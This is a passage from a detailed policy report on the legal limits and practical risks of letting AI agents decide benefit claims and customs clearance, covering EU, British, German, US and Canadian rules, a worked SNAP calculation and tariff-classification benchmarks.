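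Britain has had a similar clause since 1998, which lets a computer make social security decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the data protection rules on such decisions from February 2026. An organisation may now make a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement if it tells the person and lets them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The older, stricter rules still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. These decisions need either the person's explicit consent or a legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

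In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. A claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent, so a benefit office can seldom use the first two exceptions and needs an authorising law. The conditions are stricter for health data, much as in Britain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, but this would change little for public authorities because they would still need an authorising law.

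Having an official sign each decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Austria's highest administrative court applied the same test that month to the public employment service's scoring of job seekers. By this reasoning, an AI agent's recommendation to refuse a benefit can count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it.

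Germany has two rules that people often confuse. Under section 35a of the general administrative procedure act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a protected margin of judgement. Section 31a of the tenth book of the social code, which covers social benefits, is looser. It allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case, but the authority must consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated procedure would miss. Brazil's pension software checked that a document was attached but did not read it, so it would have had difficulty meeting that second condition. An AI agent that reads free text may meet it more easily, though the authority would have to show that the agent identifies the relevant facts.

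### Merit staffing in the United States

For many American benefits, the legal obstacle to full automation is merit staffing. This rule requires civil servants, hired and protected under merit rules, to make certain eligibility decisions in programmes that states run with mostly federal money. In SNAP, the food assistance programme, it applies to certification, the decision that a household qualifies.

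The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees SNAP at the federal level, sets rules for states' use of automation in its February 2025 memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*. States only have to notify the service of bots that follow fixed, non-discretionary rules and do the kinds of work the memo lists. They need approval before using AI or any other advanced automation not on the list. A project that departs from the regulations also needs a waiver, and one that conflicts with the statute needs a demonstration project with a robust evaluation.

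The examples on the notification list show how states divide the work between bots and civil servants. In Illinois and New Mexico, a bot processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed, and passes the report to a civil servant if it is incomplete or shows a change. Georgia's bot fills in certain applications for recertification and flags mismatches, but a civil servant recertifies the household. Texas goes furthest, because its bot compares the case file with death records and, on a perfect match, sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household. Someone wrongly listed as dead would get that notice without any official having looked at the case. Whether a tool is on the list depends more on its task than on its technology, since the list includes an Arizona telephone agent that converts callers' speech to text.

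The second memo, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), loosens the rule on staff. In March 2025 the federal personnel office had advised that states may choose their own staffing methods unless another law requires a particular one. The food assistance statute does require one, and in May 2026 the service was still reviewing how the advice applies given the statute. In the meantime, states may apply for demonstration projects in which people outside the merit system, such as contractors, certify households. The memo does not mention AI, and the 2025 approval procedure remains in effect.

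Supporters of merit staffing argue that it protects claimants. A civil servant who cannot easily be dismissed can resist pressure to reduce the number of people receiving benefits, and has no contract that pays per case closed. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the New Deal, when the United States built its safety net around a neutral civil service to ensure fair administration.

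Ho and colleagues also describe how the same rules obstruct modernisation. During the pandemic, unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff but increased its workforce by only 42%, and for much of 2020 over a third of applicants waited more than a month for money. Federal rules, they say, both reserve decisions for merit staff and require states to outsource technology, so a state can be forced to choose between missing the deadline and breaking the staffing rule. Some states experimented anyway, without clear guidance and mostly without rigorous evaluation. One claimed that its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog within a month.

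Merit staffing does not guarantee good decisions either. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures for 2023 in which nearly half of SNAP denials were improper or came without adequate notice. That is a poor record for a system built around civil servants, though it does not measure wrongful refusals, because an ineligible household can also get a defective notice. In 2006 Indiana handed much of its welfare intake to a group of companies led by IBM. State employees still made the final eligibility decisions, but they could only decide on the files that reached them. Indiana cancelled the contract three years later after complaints about lost documents and wrongful denials.

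Ho and colleagues would judge both people and machines by the risk that they wrongly deprive someone of a benefit. In their view, an agency that adopts AI without measuring this risk probably violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. This seems a better long-term rule than one based only on who decides. But agencies can apply it only once they have measured the risk, and until then merit staffing is often the only rule that requires a person to look at a refusal before it takes effect.

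### The new Union Customs Code

Customs law has developed alongside automation, and the EU's new customs code is written on the assumption that automation will be used. The official text, EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026), is dated 16 September 2026, and the code entered into force later that month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). Its main provisions on automated decisions appear in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the legislative text from August 2026. Most of the code will not apply until twelve months after its entry into force, and the rules on online sales will apply from July 2028. Until the new provisions apply, the 2013 code governs clearance.

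Article 38 addresses the problem on which the claim in Pintarich failed. It provides that acts an authority performs through the new central data platform remain that authority's acts "even if they have been automated". Article 55 requires authorities to choose which goods to control primarily by automated risk analysis. Under the definitions, either an automatic process or a human assessment may establish whether a risk is present.

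Under Article 77, the authorities must release goods if the paperwork conditions are met and no control has found a reason to refuse. They must refuse release if they have evidence that the goods break the rules or that the data are inaccurate, and suspend it if they have reason to believe that the goods do not comply. The article does not require an official to take these steps. If the authorities have not selected goods for a control within a reasonable period, which the Commission will define, the law treats the goods as released even without a decision. The most trusted traders, known as Trust and Check traders, may release goods on the authorities' behalf.

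Adverse decisions carry more conditions. Before making one, the authority must ordinarily give the person its grounds and hear their response, with exceptions for safety threats and fraud investigations, among others. If a system refuses a consignment within seconds, the authority would have to add a pause for the hearing or show that an exception applies.

Under Article 66, an authority that finds non-compliant goods in one consignment must assess whether goods in others present a similar risk. It may then deem those goods non-compliant too, unless the importer proves otherwise. If software applied this rule, one mistaken finding about a model of charger could stop thousands of parcels and put the burden of proof on their importers, as Robodebt did with welfare recipients. An official should confirm the first finding before software applies it to other consignments.

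### Discretion, and facts that need weighing

The word "may" usually signals discretion, as in the Australian amendment on cancelled payments. A program that always takes the permitted step has not exercised that discretion. Programmers could code a list of exceptions, but a person whose circumstances nobody foresaw would still get the standard answer. This is the main reason for Germany's bar, and the new Emirati decree-law sets a similar limit.

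An agency that checks only for discretion or a protected margin of judgement could wrongly conclude that a decision is suitable for automation. For example, whether two people live together as a couple involves neither under German law, because the question has only one right legal answer and a court can review that answer in full. Yet deciding it can mean weighing shared bills, sleeping arrangements and contradictory statements. An agency building a rules engine would soon notice the mistake, because no one could write the rule. An AI agent will produce an answer for any file, so the agency has to ask separately whether trained officials, given the same file, would agree on the facts.

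For many decisions, an agency can let software approve clear cases and send everything else to staff. Canada's immigration department has done this with some visitor visas. Its system can find an applicant eligible, but an officer makes any refusal. This limits wrongful refusals by the software, but applicants outside the clear cases, who may mostly be people with irregular work or foreign documents, wait longer. Wrongful awards also become more likely, and people who receive benefits in error may have to repay them years later.

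### Reversibility and harm

An agency can correct almost any decision on paper, but a wrong decision can do lasting harm before it is corrected. If a family's housing benefit is stopped in error, back payment returns the money, but the family may already have been evicted. The size of a payment is therefore a poor guide to harm. Fifty euros a week may matter more to someone without savings than a much larger tax refund matters to someone with savings.

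Since 2019, Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has addressed this question by requiring departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places each system on one of four levels.

| Level | Expected impact | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system alone |
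| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

This is clearer than most legal tests, and it covers businesses as well as individuals. Its weakness is the scoring. The department answers the questions about its own system, and a total above 50% puts the system on level III. If its planned safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. A system that starts at 55% then drops to level II and no longer needs a human decision. Good safeguards do reduce risk, but the deduction can let a department drop the human decision, the most important safeguard, by promising others. Departments have to publish the completed questionnaires, so outsiders can at least check the answers.

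Reversibility also depends on how the agency designs the process. If an alert about a change in income is mistaken, the household loses no money if the benefit continues while staff check, but may be unable to pay a month's rent if the benefit stops first. Delaying the effect of adverse decisions is an inexpensive safeguard that works even when nobody knows how often the system errs.

Customs errors vary in how easily they can be reversed. An authority can collect unpaid duty after releasing the goods, since the new code allows it to check data, accounts and goods later. It can't easily retrieve a dangerous toy once a child has it. A wrongful hold can usually be reversed, unless the goods perish or the delay loses the trader a customer.

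### What the agency must assess, and who approves

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and its duties add to those in data protection law. Its high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A listed system needs risk management, data governance and a design that lets people oversee it effectively. The oversight requirement does not mean that a person must decide each case. Before first using the system, a public authority must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, including who it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the authority will do if the harm occurs.

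These duties were to apply from August 2026, but a vote in June approved a package of simplifications (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the date for listed systems is now 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The duties themselves have not changed, and the separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August. The act as first adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for automated evaluations of people that lead to decisions with legal effects.

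The AI Act has two gaps. It does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, so a new system like Robodebt could fall outside it, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. Its high-risk list also omits customs work on goods. The list's entries on border control concern people, such as travellers and asylum seekers, and the act's preamble states that systems for customs authorities' administrative proceedings do not count as law enforcement systems. An AI agent that assigns HS codes is therefore not subject to the act's strictest duties, and Article 22 rarely applies because it protects individuals and most importers are companies. A customs authority that wants an impact assessment will usually have to order one itself.

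American federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace an earlier one. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and it presumes this for decisions on federal benefits. Agencies must meet seven minimum practices for such systems:

- testing before deployment
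- an AI impact assessment
- monitoring for performance and adverse effects
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a way to intervene
- a remedy or appeal for those affected
- consultation of users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet them. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, which is the first thing to check when judging a federal system. The memo does not bind the states, which decide SNAP and unemployment claims.

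The USDA Food and Nutrition Service requires a state that wants to use AI in SNAP to explain how the design reduces bias and how the system will affect staff duties, security, privacy and access to the programme. The state must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit individual actions when someone appeals. The audit requirement is the most useful, because a state that cannot reconstruct what an agent did in one case learns this before launch. The Food and Nutrition Service is also better placed to refuse a system than an official inside the agency that has already paid for it.

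### Three cases

When a household that receives a benefit reports at its yearly renewal that nothing has changed, British and German law allow a computer to decide the renewal. In the US SNAP programme, a bot may process a periodic report that shows no changes, but a civil servant has to recertify the household when its certification period ends. Continuing a benefit is a good candidate for full automation if the registers agree with the household's answers, because the decision takes little judgement and a wrongly continued payment does limited harm if the next check comes soon. A rules engine can usually handle it. An official should decide whether to stop or cut the benefit, because a mistake there does more harm. An official should also handle any renewal in which the person has added a note that the software can't account for.

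The answers for a first claim for disability benefit are nearly the opposite. The claim relies on health data, so European and British law require a firmer legal basis. Two doctors' reports can support different conclusions about whether someone can work, even where the law leaves no discretion. A wrongful refusal may cost the claimant a year's income. The claim probably belongs at level III of Canada's scale, where a person must decide. The AI Act and M-25-21 both put an AI system used for this decision in their strictest class for benefits.

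Decisions that a person must make can still be sped up. The US Social Security Administration uses a statistical model to identify claims that are very likely to succeed, and an examiner decides those first. An AI agent could similarly collect medical records and point out what is missing. The official should see the records themselves, because after the SCHUFA ruling, a decision based only on a summary and a recommendation may not count as human.

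A person cannot realistically decide every case involving a low-value parcel, such as a 40-euro order from an online shop. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024. At one minute each, examining them would occupy roughly 48,000 officials full-time. The duty exemption for goods worth up to 150 euros has ended (European Commission, 2026), so each parcel now also requires a decision about duty. A mistake in that decision costs a few euros, and the authority can correct it later.

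Deciding when software may release parcels without a person is harder where safety is at stake. Automatic release is acceptable for a phone case. For a battery or a medicine, the authority should first decide how many dangerous items it is prepared to let through, and inspect enough parcels at random to know whether it is staying within that limit. Software can suspend release when it finds a warning sign, but an official should normally see the evidence before a parcel is finally refused, particularly if the finding will count against other parcels.

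## Handling a benefit claim from application to payment

An AI agent that handles a whole benefit claim has to take in the application, identify the claimant, read the documents, compare them with government records, apply the eligibility rules, calculate the amount, issue the notice and the payment, and later renew the award. Mistakes in the first four steps are the hardest to find, because the later steps treat their results as facts.

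In this example, a woman with two children applies for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Her employer pays her 900 dollars every two weeks. At present a civil servant would have to certify her household, so the example shows what an agent would do if the law let it certify households itself.

### Intake and identity

At intake, the agent opens a file, records the application date and asks for whatever is missing. SNAP normally pays from that date. If the agent instead records the date the last document arrived, three weeks later, the household loses three weeks of food benefits. Nothing in the file looks wrong afterwards, and the claimant would have to know the rule to notice the error.

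Claimants may themselves use AI agents to fill in the form. Propel, a company that makes an app for people on benefits, tested leading consumer AI agents on SNAP applications. According to Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, the agents found the right website and started the application, and the best of them uploaded documents and noticed discrepancies. The agents also entered wrong information and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. Propel has a stake in the subject because it wants to help set a standard for such agents, but these findings don't make the technology look good.

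Propel also recalls that in 2015 the software company Intuit faxed SNAP applications to states for users of its tax program, and some arrived containing only special characters. A form with a plausible but wrong wage that the claimant never checked is more dangerous, because it is harder for a clerk to spot.

The agent next must check whether the claimant already has a record. It can mistakenly attach her claim to somebody else's record or create a duplicate for her. Some states keep a person involved in this step. According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, a bot in New Mexico registers an application by itself only if the applicant is already in the eligibility system, and otherwise a civil servant completes the registration. Kentucky's software scans and uploads documents, but a civil servant assigns them to a case. A wrong match tends to produce facts that make no sense, such as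 a job in a town where the claimant has never lived. She would see the mistake at once if the notice listed the facts behind the decision.

### Documents and records

An agent reads a payslip to extract the gross pay, the pay period and the employer. It can mistake net pay for gross, treat a week of overtime as normal, or use last year's slip. It can also get the pay frequency wrong, since a slip for 900 dollars may look much the same whether it covers two weeks or half a month. These errors all produce believable figures, so a check for impossible values won't catch them. A better check uses other information on the slips, such as the pay dates. Dates 14 days apart mean 26 payments a year, while someone paid twice a month receives 24.

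The agent then compares the documents with registers of wages, other benefits and deaths. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reprints a 2020 California hearing decision in which this step worked. A San Diego man who lived alone and worked part-time in a shop was receiving food assistance when a payment report showed the county that he was also getting 900 dollars of unemployment benefit every two weeks. California treats such reports as verified on receipt, and the county moved to end his food assistance. At the hearing he agreed he received the money but said somebody had told him it would not count.

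Matching goes wrong when a register entry is correct but covers a different period, as with MiDAS, or belongs to a different person. If the agent always accepts the register over the payslip, it will then wrongly accuse the claimant or refuse the claim. Always accepting the payslip instead would miss second jobs.

### Eligibility and the amount

The San Diego case also shows how an agent can apply a real rule to the wrong person. There were two gross income limits for a single person, 1,354 dollars a month in general and 2,082 dollars for households in a broader category. The man's income totalled 2,678.41 dollars, which was above both limits, so it didn't matter which one was used. For somebody on 1,700 dollars, using the wrong limit could have changed the decision, and the applicant could not have spotted the mistake from a notice saying only that income "exceeds the limit".

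Household composition causes similar trouble. SNAP generally counts people as one household if they live together and buy and prepare food together. If the woman in the example lives with her sister, the agent has to find out whether they buy and prepare food together, because the answer affects the household's size, income and the limit that applies.

Once the facts are settled, the SNAP calculation is short:

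- net income = gross income − 20% of earnings − a standard deduction − other deductions, including one for high housing costs
- monthly benefit = the maximum for the household's size − 30% of net income

Federal rules convert pay received every two weeks to monthly income by multiplying it by 2.15. An agent that misreads the woman's payslip as twice-monthly multiplies by 2 instead and understates her income.

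| | Every two weeks (correct) | Twice a month (misread) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | 900 × 2.15 = 1,935.00 | 900 × 2 = 1,800.00 |
| After the 20% deduction | 1,548.00 | 1,440.00 |
| 30% of that | 464.40 | 432.00 |

The standard deduction and the maximum benefit are the same in both columns, so they don't affect the difference. The agent pays the household 32.40 dollars a month too much, or about 194 dollars over six months, and the state may later claim the excess back. If the agent instead misread a twice-monthly payslip as a two-weekly one, it would underpay a family by the same amount.

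The housing deduction can make the error bigger. It covers housing costs above half of the income that remains after the other deductions, up to a cap for most households. The agent has understated that income by 108 dollars. If the woman's rent is high enough to qualify and the deduction stays below the cap, the deduction is also 54 dollars too large. Her net income is then 162 dollars too low and her benefit 48.60 dollars too high.

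She is unlikely to notice the error. In most months she gets two payslips of 900 dollars, so 1,800 looks right to her and the correct figure of 1,935 would look wrong.

The factor varies. The county in the San Diego case multiplied 900 dollars by 2.167 to get 1,950.30. An agent that used 2.15 there would overpay a worker on the same wage by less than four dollars a month. It would repeat the error for everyone with that pay pattern, and no single file would look odd enough to prompt a complaint.

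### Notice, payment and renewal

If a payment goes to an old bank account, the claimant notices within days because the money doesn't arrive. A wrong reason in a letter can go unnoticed for much longer, because finding it requires comparing the letter with the file, which the agency holds. An agent should therefore generate the notice from the recorded facts and the rule it applied, and include both in the text, including the pay frequency and the income limit.

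At renewal, the agent asks whether anything has changed and checks the registers again. In Kentucky, a telephone agent already processes reports of no change and records the caller's spoken signature. Renewing claims this way preserves old errors. If the agent misread the pay frequency in the first year, the woman can truthfully say that nothing has changed, and the overpayment continues.

Households also lose benefits at renewal because they don't return a form in time. According to Propel, 17 million people lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for procedural reasons such as this when states resumed eligibility checks after the pandemic. Some of them may no longer have qualified. An agent could send reminders, as Kentucky's does when a caller hasn't yet provided required information, or retrieve the missing wage record itself. But it could also close every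 late case one minute after the deadline, which staff in a busy office would rarely have time to do.

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each of the eight steps right in 99% of cases, and errors at different steps are independent, about 92% of cases (0.99⁸) will be free of errors. An office handling 100,000 claims a year would then make at least one mistake in roughly 7,700 of them. At 95% per step, only 66% of cases would be free of errors. For 99% of cases to be free of errors, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.87% of the time.

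Errors at different steps are correlated, because a blurred scan or an irregular job makes several steps harder at once. If all the errors fell in the same files, only 1% of cases would contain an error. If no file contained more than one, 8% would. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the highest possible number of people affected. But clustered errors fall on claimants with complicated lives, and an average accuracy figure does not show this.

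The calculation also treats each step as a single act. If a claim has ten documents and the agent reads each correctly 99% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of misreading at least one before it looks at a register. But many errors, such as a misspelt employer's name, change nothing, and checks catch others. Checks that caught half of the errors at every step would raise the 92% to about 96%. Comparing a payslip with a wage register can catch a misreading, but a second pass by the same model over the same blurred scan may repeat it.

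Claimants have to find the errors that the checks miss. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid but missed out on it in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system. She had to push for months to get the decision reversed, and she wanted to give up even though she is a former bank manager who calls herself tech-savvy.

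### One model for everything, or a model and a rules engine

An agency can have a language model read the file and the policy manual, decide the claim, set the amount and write the letter. Or it can have the model fill in a fixed list of facts, such as gross pay, pay frequency and household size, and use a rules engine to apply the law to them.

The rules engine makes the payslip error easier to find and repair, but does not prevent it. If the input is wrongly recorded as "900 dollars" and "twice a month", the engine will return 1,800 dollars every time. Because pay frequency is now a database field, staff can list all the cases recorded as "twice a month" with pay dates 14 days apart, correct the field and rerun the calculation. When a language model decides everything, the frequency may appear only in a generated explanation, or not at all.

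**Ambiguous law.** California counts income that a recipient can "reasonably" expect to receive and leaves out income that is uncertain. The man in San Diego testified that his unemployment benefit might end that month. Without it, his income would have been 728 dollars, well below both limits, so the decision for the following months depended heavily on how "reasonably" was read. A language model will pick an answer. A rules engine needs a yes or a no in a field called something like "income expected to continue". If the model fills in that field, it has made the legal judgement, and everyone who handles the case afterwards will treat it as a fact. A safer design would let the field take a third value, "uncertain", which sends the case to an official.

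When documents are missing, a model that decides the whole claim may work from what it has, for example by treating one payslip as typical of the month. If the model instead fills in fields for a rules engine, the engine can stop when a required field is empty. This works only if the model is allowed to leave the field empty, and developers who reward complete forms will get guesses. Brazil's online forms forced similar guesses from claimants. Recording the document and line behind each fact helps expose guesses, because the model has no line to cite for a guess.

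**Changed rules.** SNAP's maximum benefits and deductions change every October. An agency using a language model can supply the new figures the same day, but the model may also have been trained on several years of old ones, and no one can inspect it to confirm which it will use. A rules engine keeps applying the old rule to everyone until programmers change it, as Australia's compliance software did. They can then run last year's cases through both versions and list every household whose benefit changes. Either system needs a record of which rule applied on which date, because a claim filed in September can include October's benefit.

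Recoding takes staff and time, which many agencies lack. Pradhan and colleagues report that changes required by the 2025 federal tax and spending law are inundating the systems that decide Medicaid eligibility, which already had a history of errors. The best argument for the all-in-one model is that it can start working from the text of a new rule before programmers have coded it. For fixed limits and amounts, however, the case for a rules engine seems much stronger, because the agency can show that the system applies the new rule, not just that the rule is in its instructions.

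### Using models to write and check the rules

A middle course is to have a language model translate the policy into code once, have experts check the code, and then use a rules engine to apply it to every claim. This lets a lawyer find any misreading of the law before launch.

Georgetown University's Beeck Center, which works on digital government, tested AI models on SNAP and Medicaid policy in four experiments, described in *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025). The models extracted rules best when they were given the policy documents and a well-made template to fill in. They wrote better code when the prompt was detailed and the policy logic simple. Ordinary web chatbots gave mixed results and often presented wrong information in easy, readable language. The center concluded that people must review what the models produce. Benefit law contains many complex rules, so reviewers would need to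 spend most of their time on the provisions where the models did worst.

Tax returns offer a comparison between AI models and ordinary software. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from the tax software company Column Tax, gave models all the facts for 51 simplified US federal returns, so they only had to apply the rules and calculate, not read documents. The best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. Models misused tax tables, miscalculated and misjudged eligibility for credits. Those models date from mid-2025 and newer ones are much stronger, so the score doesn't show what an agent can do now. But ordinary tax software already gets such returns right at almost no cost, and it is hard to see why an agency would give up that certainty.

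Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had language models pass the calculation to a solver, a program that works out what follows from formal rules. They tested variants of this system on a standard set of invented tax cases. Results improved greatly when they supplied the law in formal form from the start and gave the model examples of how to write down the facts of a case. The invented cases state their facts in clean sentences, so the experiment doesn't test whether the system can extract facts from documents such as payslips.

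Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used a solver for another purpose, to check whether the reason given in a benefit notice can legally support the outcome. OpenAI's model o1 first translated California's food assistance rules into formal statements, each with its citation, and then translated the county's explanation into the same vocabulary. The solver tested whether the explanation, the facts and the outcome were consistent with each other under the law. If they were not, it returned the conflicting provisions.

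The test used 50 real hearing decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The researchers made a faulty copy of each decision by reversing the outcome but keeping the explanation, so that, for example, a letter about excessive income now granted the benefit. The system judged all cases correctly in four categories and 90% of cases in the fifth, student status. It was less accurate at naming the provision at fault. It scored 0.83 for citizenship and 0.51 for income, where 1 means that it returned exactly the right provisions.

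A reversed outcome is about the easiest contradiction to detect. The letter explaining a wrongful refusal usually agrees with the decision, so "income exceeds the limit" would pass this check even if the income came from a misread payslip. The researchers also chose cases that turned on a single provision, and they state that a failed explanation does not mean the decision was wrong. The method could stop an agency from sending out incoherent letters, which would be useful when a language model generates thousands of them, but it cannot establish whether the claimant should have received the money.

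### Who decides in Kansas, Michigan and Worcestershire

Kansas seems to come closest to automating claim decisions. Its labour department replaced a 1970s unemployment benefit system in 29 months, and PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that software now decides some claims ("auto-adjudication") while staff handle those that need judgement. It is doubtful that any AI is involved in the decisions. StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) lists the department's uses of AI as chatbots, transcription and help with writing software. Government Technology's *How Kansas modernized unemployment insurance the smart way*, a case study sponsored by the project's cloud supplier, Amazon Web Services, quotes the state's labour secretary on "multiple AI-driven pipelines" but does not say that any of them decides a claim.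 Coded rules probably settle the simple claims, and officials decide the rest. None of these accounts gives the share of claims decided automatically or an error rate.

In Michigan, a civil servant decides each SNAP case, but the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) first uses AI and coded indicators to check it for errors and inconsistencies. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that MiCARA carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars per review. A senior official called this "a massive improvement". The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags correct cases. Without that rate, nobody can tell how much of the $150,000 was real error, or how many families waited longer while a specialist looked into a false alarm.

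Other states are buying similar tools because a new federal law will make most states with high SNAP payment error rates pay part of the benefits themselves. Nevada has spent about 1 million dollars on software that gives potential errors a risk score, so that staff can check the most likely ones first. The vendor, SAS, says the software helped staff find 130,000 dollars in monthly overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027. Officials in all three states say that caseworkers still make the decisions. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested, and the published results offer little evidence to the contrary. Nevada's figure covers only overpayments, so it doesn't show how well the software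 finds households that are paid too little.

Worcestershire County Council in England uses an AI agent in a much smaller decision, whether a resident gets a concessionary bus pass. According to Lepone (2026), in *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*, the agent checks uploaded documents and flags unsuitable photographs, wrong dates of birth and inadequate proof of address. In its first eight months, it checked nearly 7,500 documents for almost 2,500 applications. It found hundreds of problems early enough for applicants to fix them without repeated calls to the council. A person reviews each application before the final decision, so the agent covers only intake and document reading, two of the eight steps. The published figures include the problems it found but not the ones it missed. With about ten applications a day, staff could recheck a sample of the documents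 that the agent passed.

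## Clearing goods through customs from declaration to release

Importers, brokers and carriers now use AI agents to prepare customs declarations, and authorities use AI to help decide which goods to stop. A claim that AI "clears" goods could refer to either side, and the two sides have different aims and legal duties.

For example, an importer buys a consignment of 2,000 spools of filament for 3D printers, paying 20,000 euros for the goods and 1,500 euros for freight and insurance. The filament is a 1.75-millimetre-thick strand of polylactic acid (PLA), a plastic usually made from plant sugars.

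The broker's agent reads the invoice, the packing list and the transport document, and enters the HS code, value and origin. The authority's system checks that the declaration is complete, looks for any licence the goods need, calculates the duty and gives the consignment a risk score. If the score is low, the authority normally releases the goods. If it is high, officials may ask for documents, X-ray the consignment or open it. After release, the authority can still audit the importer's records.

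### A code that turns on a legal note

The tariff has a subheading, 3907.70, that names polylactic acid. A model that matches words will choose it, and so might a busy clerk. The correct code takes three steps to find:

1. Headings 39.01 to 39.14 cover plastics only in "primary forms". A legal note to chapter 39 limits these to liquids, pastes, powders, granules, flakes and similar bulk forms, which rules out filament and therefore 3907.70.
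2. Heading 39.16 covers plastic monofilament, a single solid strand, if it is more than 1 millimetre across. At 1.75 millimetres, the filament qualifies.
3. The first two subheadings of 39.16 are for polymers of ethylene and of vinyl chloride. PLA is neither, so the code is 3916.90, for other plastics.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses PLA filament to explain why language models misclassify goods. The paper's own system looks up chapter notes before choosing a heading, but in testing it still misclassified the filament under 3907.70.

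In other cases the rule is simple, but the description omits a fact the rule depends on. A hot-rolled stainless steel plate 12 millimetres thick has the code 7219.21, and a similar plate 6 millimetres thick has 7219.22. If the invoice doesn't give the thickness, the agent should ask the importer, because it can't work out the thickness from the tariff.

### Value and origin

The customs value is normally the price the importer actually paid, plus some additions. The EU adds freight and insurance up to its border, but the United States does not. The filament's value in the EU is therefore 21,500 euros, and at an illustrative duty rate of 6%, the duty is 1,290 euros. An agent that omits the freight declares a duty of only 1,200 euros. Other additions, such as royalties the buyer owes to a brand owner, may appear only in a contract that the agent was not given.

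An authority's system can compare the declared price with prices for similar goods. A low price may be a sign of fraud, or the importer may have bought surplus stock cheaply. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, the authority can ask for evidence and, if it still has doubts, use another valuation method, but it can't simply impose a minimum price.

Origin can depend on the code. Suppose a factory makes the filament from imported PLA granules, and a trade agreement removes the duty if the product falls under a different four-digit heading from its materials. The granules belong under 39.07 and the filament under 39.16, so the filament enters duty-free. If the agent puts the filament under 39.07 too, the heading appears unchanged, and the importer pays 1,290 euros it doesn't owe. The authority loses no revenue, so it has little reason to look for the mistake.

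### How well models classify goods

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 632 products from a large online marketplace, with the untidy descriptions typical of such sites. The models had to give a ten-digit code, in which the first six digits are international and the last four national. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested models on 200 rulings in which US customs had settled a product's code, and trained an open model, Llama 3.3, on about 18,000 other rulings.

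In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for China's customs administration, used the 632 marketplace products again. They made the model follow a fixed sequence instead of letting an agent plan its own search. The model extracts the product's attributes, retrieves about 40 headings, narrows them to ten, reads the legal notes, keeps three headings and then picks a subheading.

Wang, Tan and Chen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Hierarchical Search for Regulation-Driven Fine-Grained Classification*, built two sets of 370 products from the Chinese tariff, one simple and one hard. Their system moves down the tariff level by level and compares only the branches below its current position, together with their exclusions and thresholds. This helps with products such as a plug-in hybrid car with a petrol engine, whose correct code is 8703.60. A model may classify the car by its engine alone,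 under 8703.23, or take the electric motor into account but choose 8703.40, which covers hybrids that can't be charged from a socket.

| Test | Products | System | Six digits | Ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 632 marketplace listings | GPT-5 alone, with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| | | Best agent: GPT-5 with images and web search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| | | Human experts | – | 95.0% |
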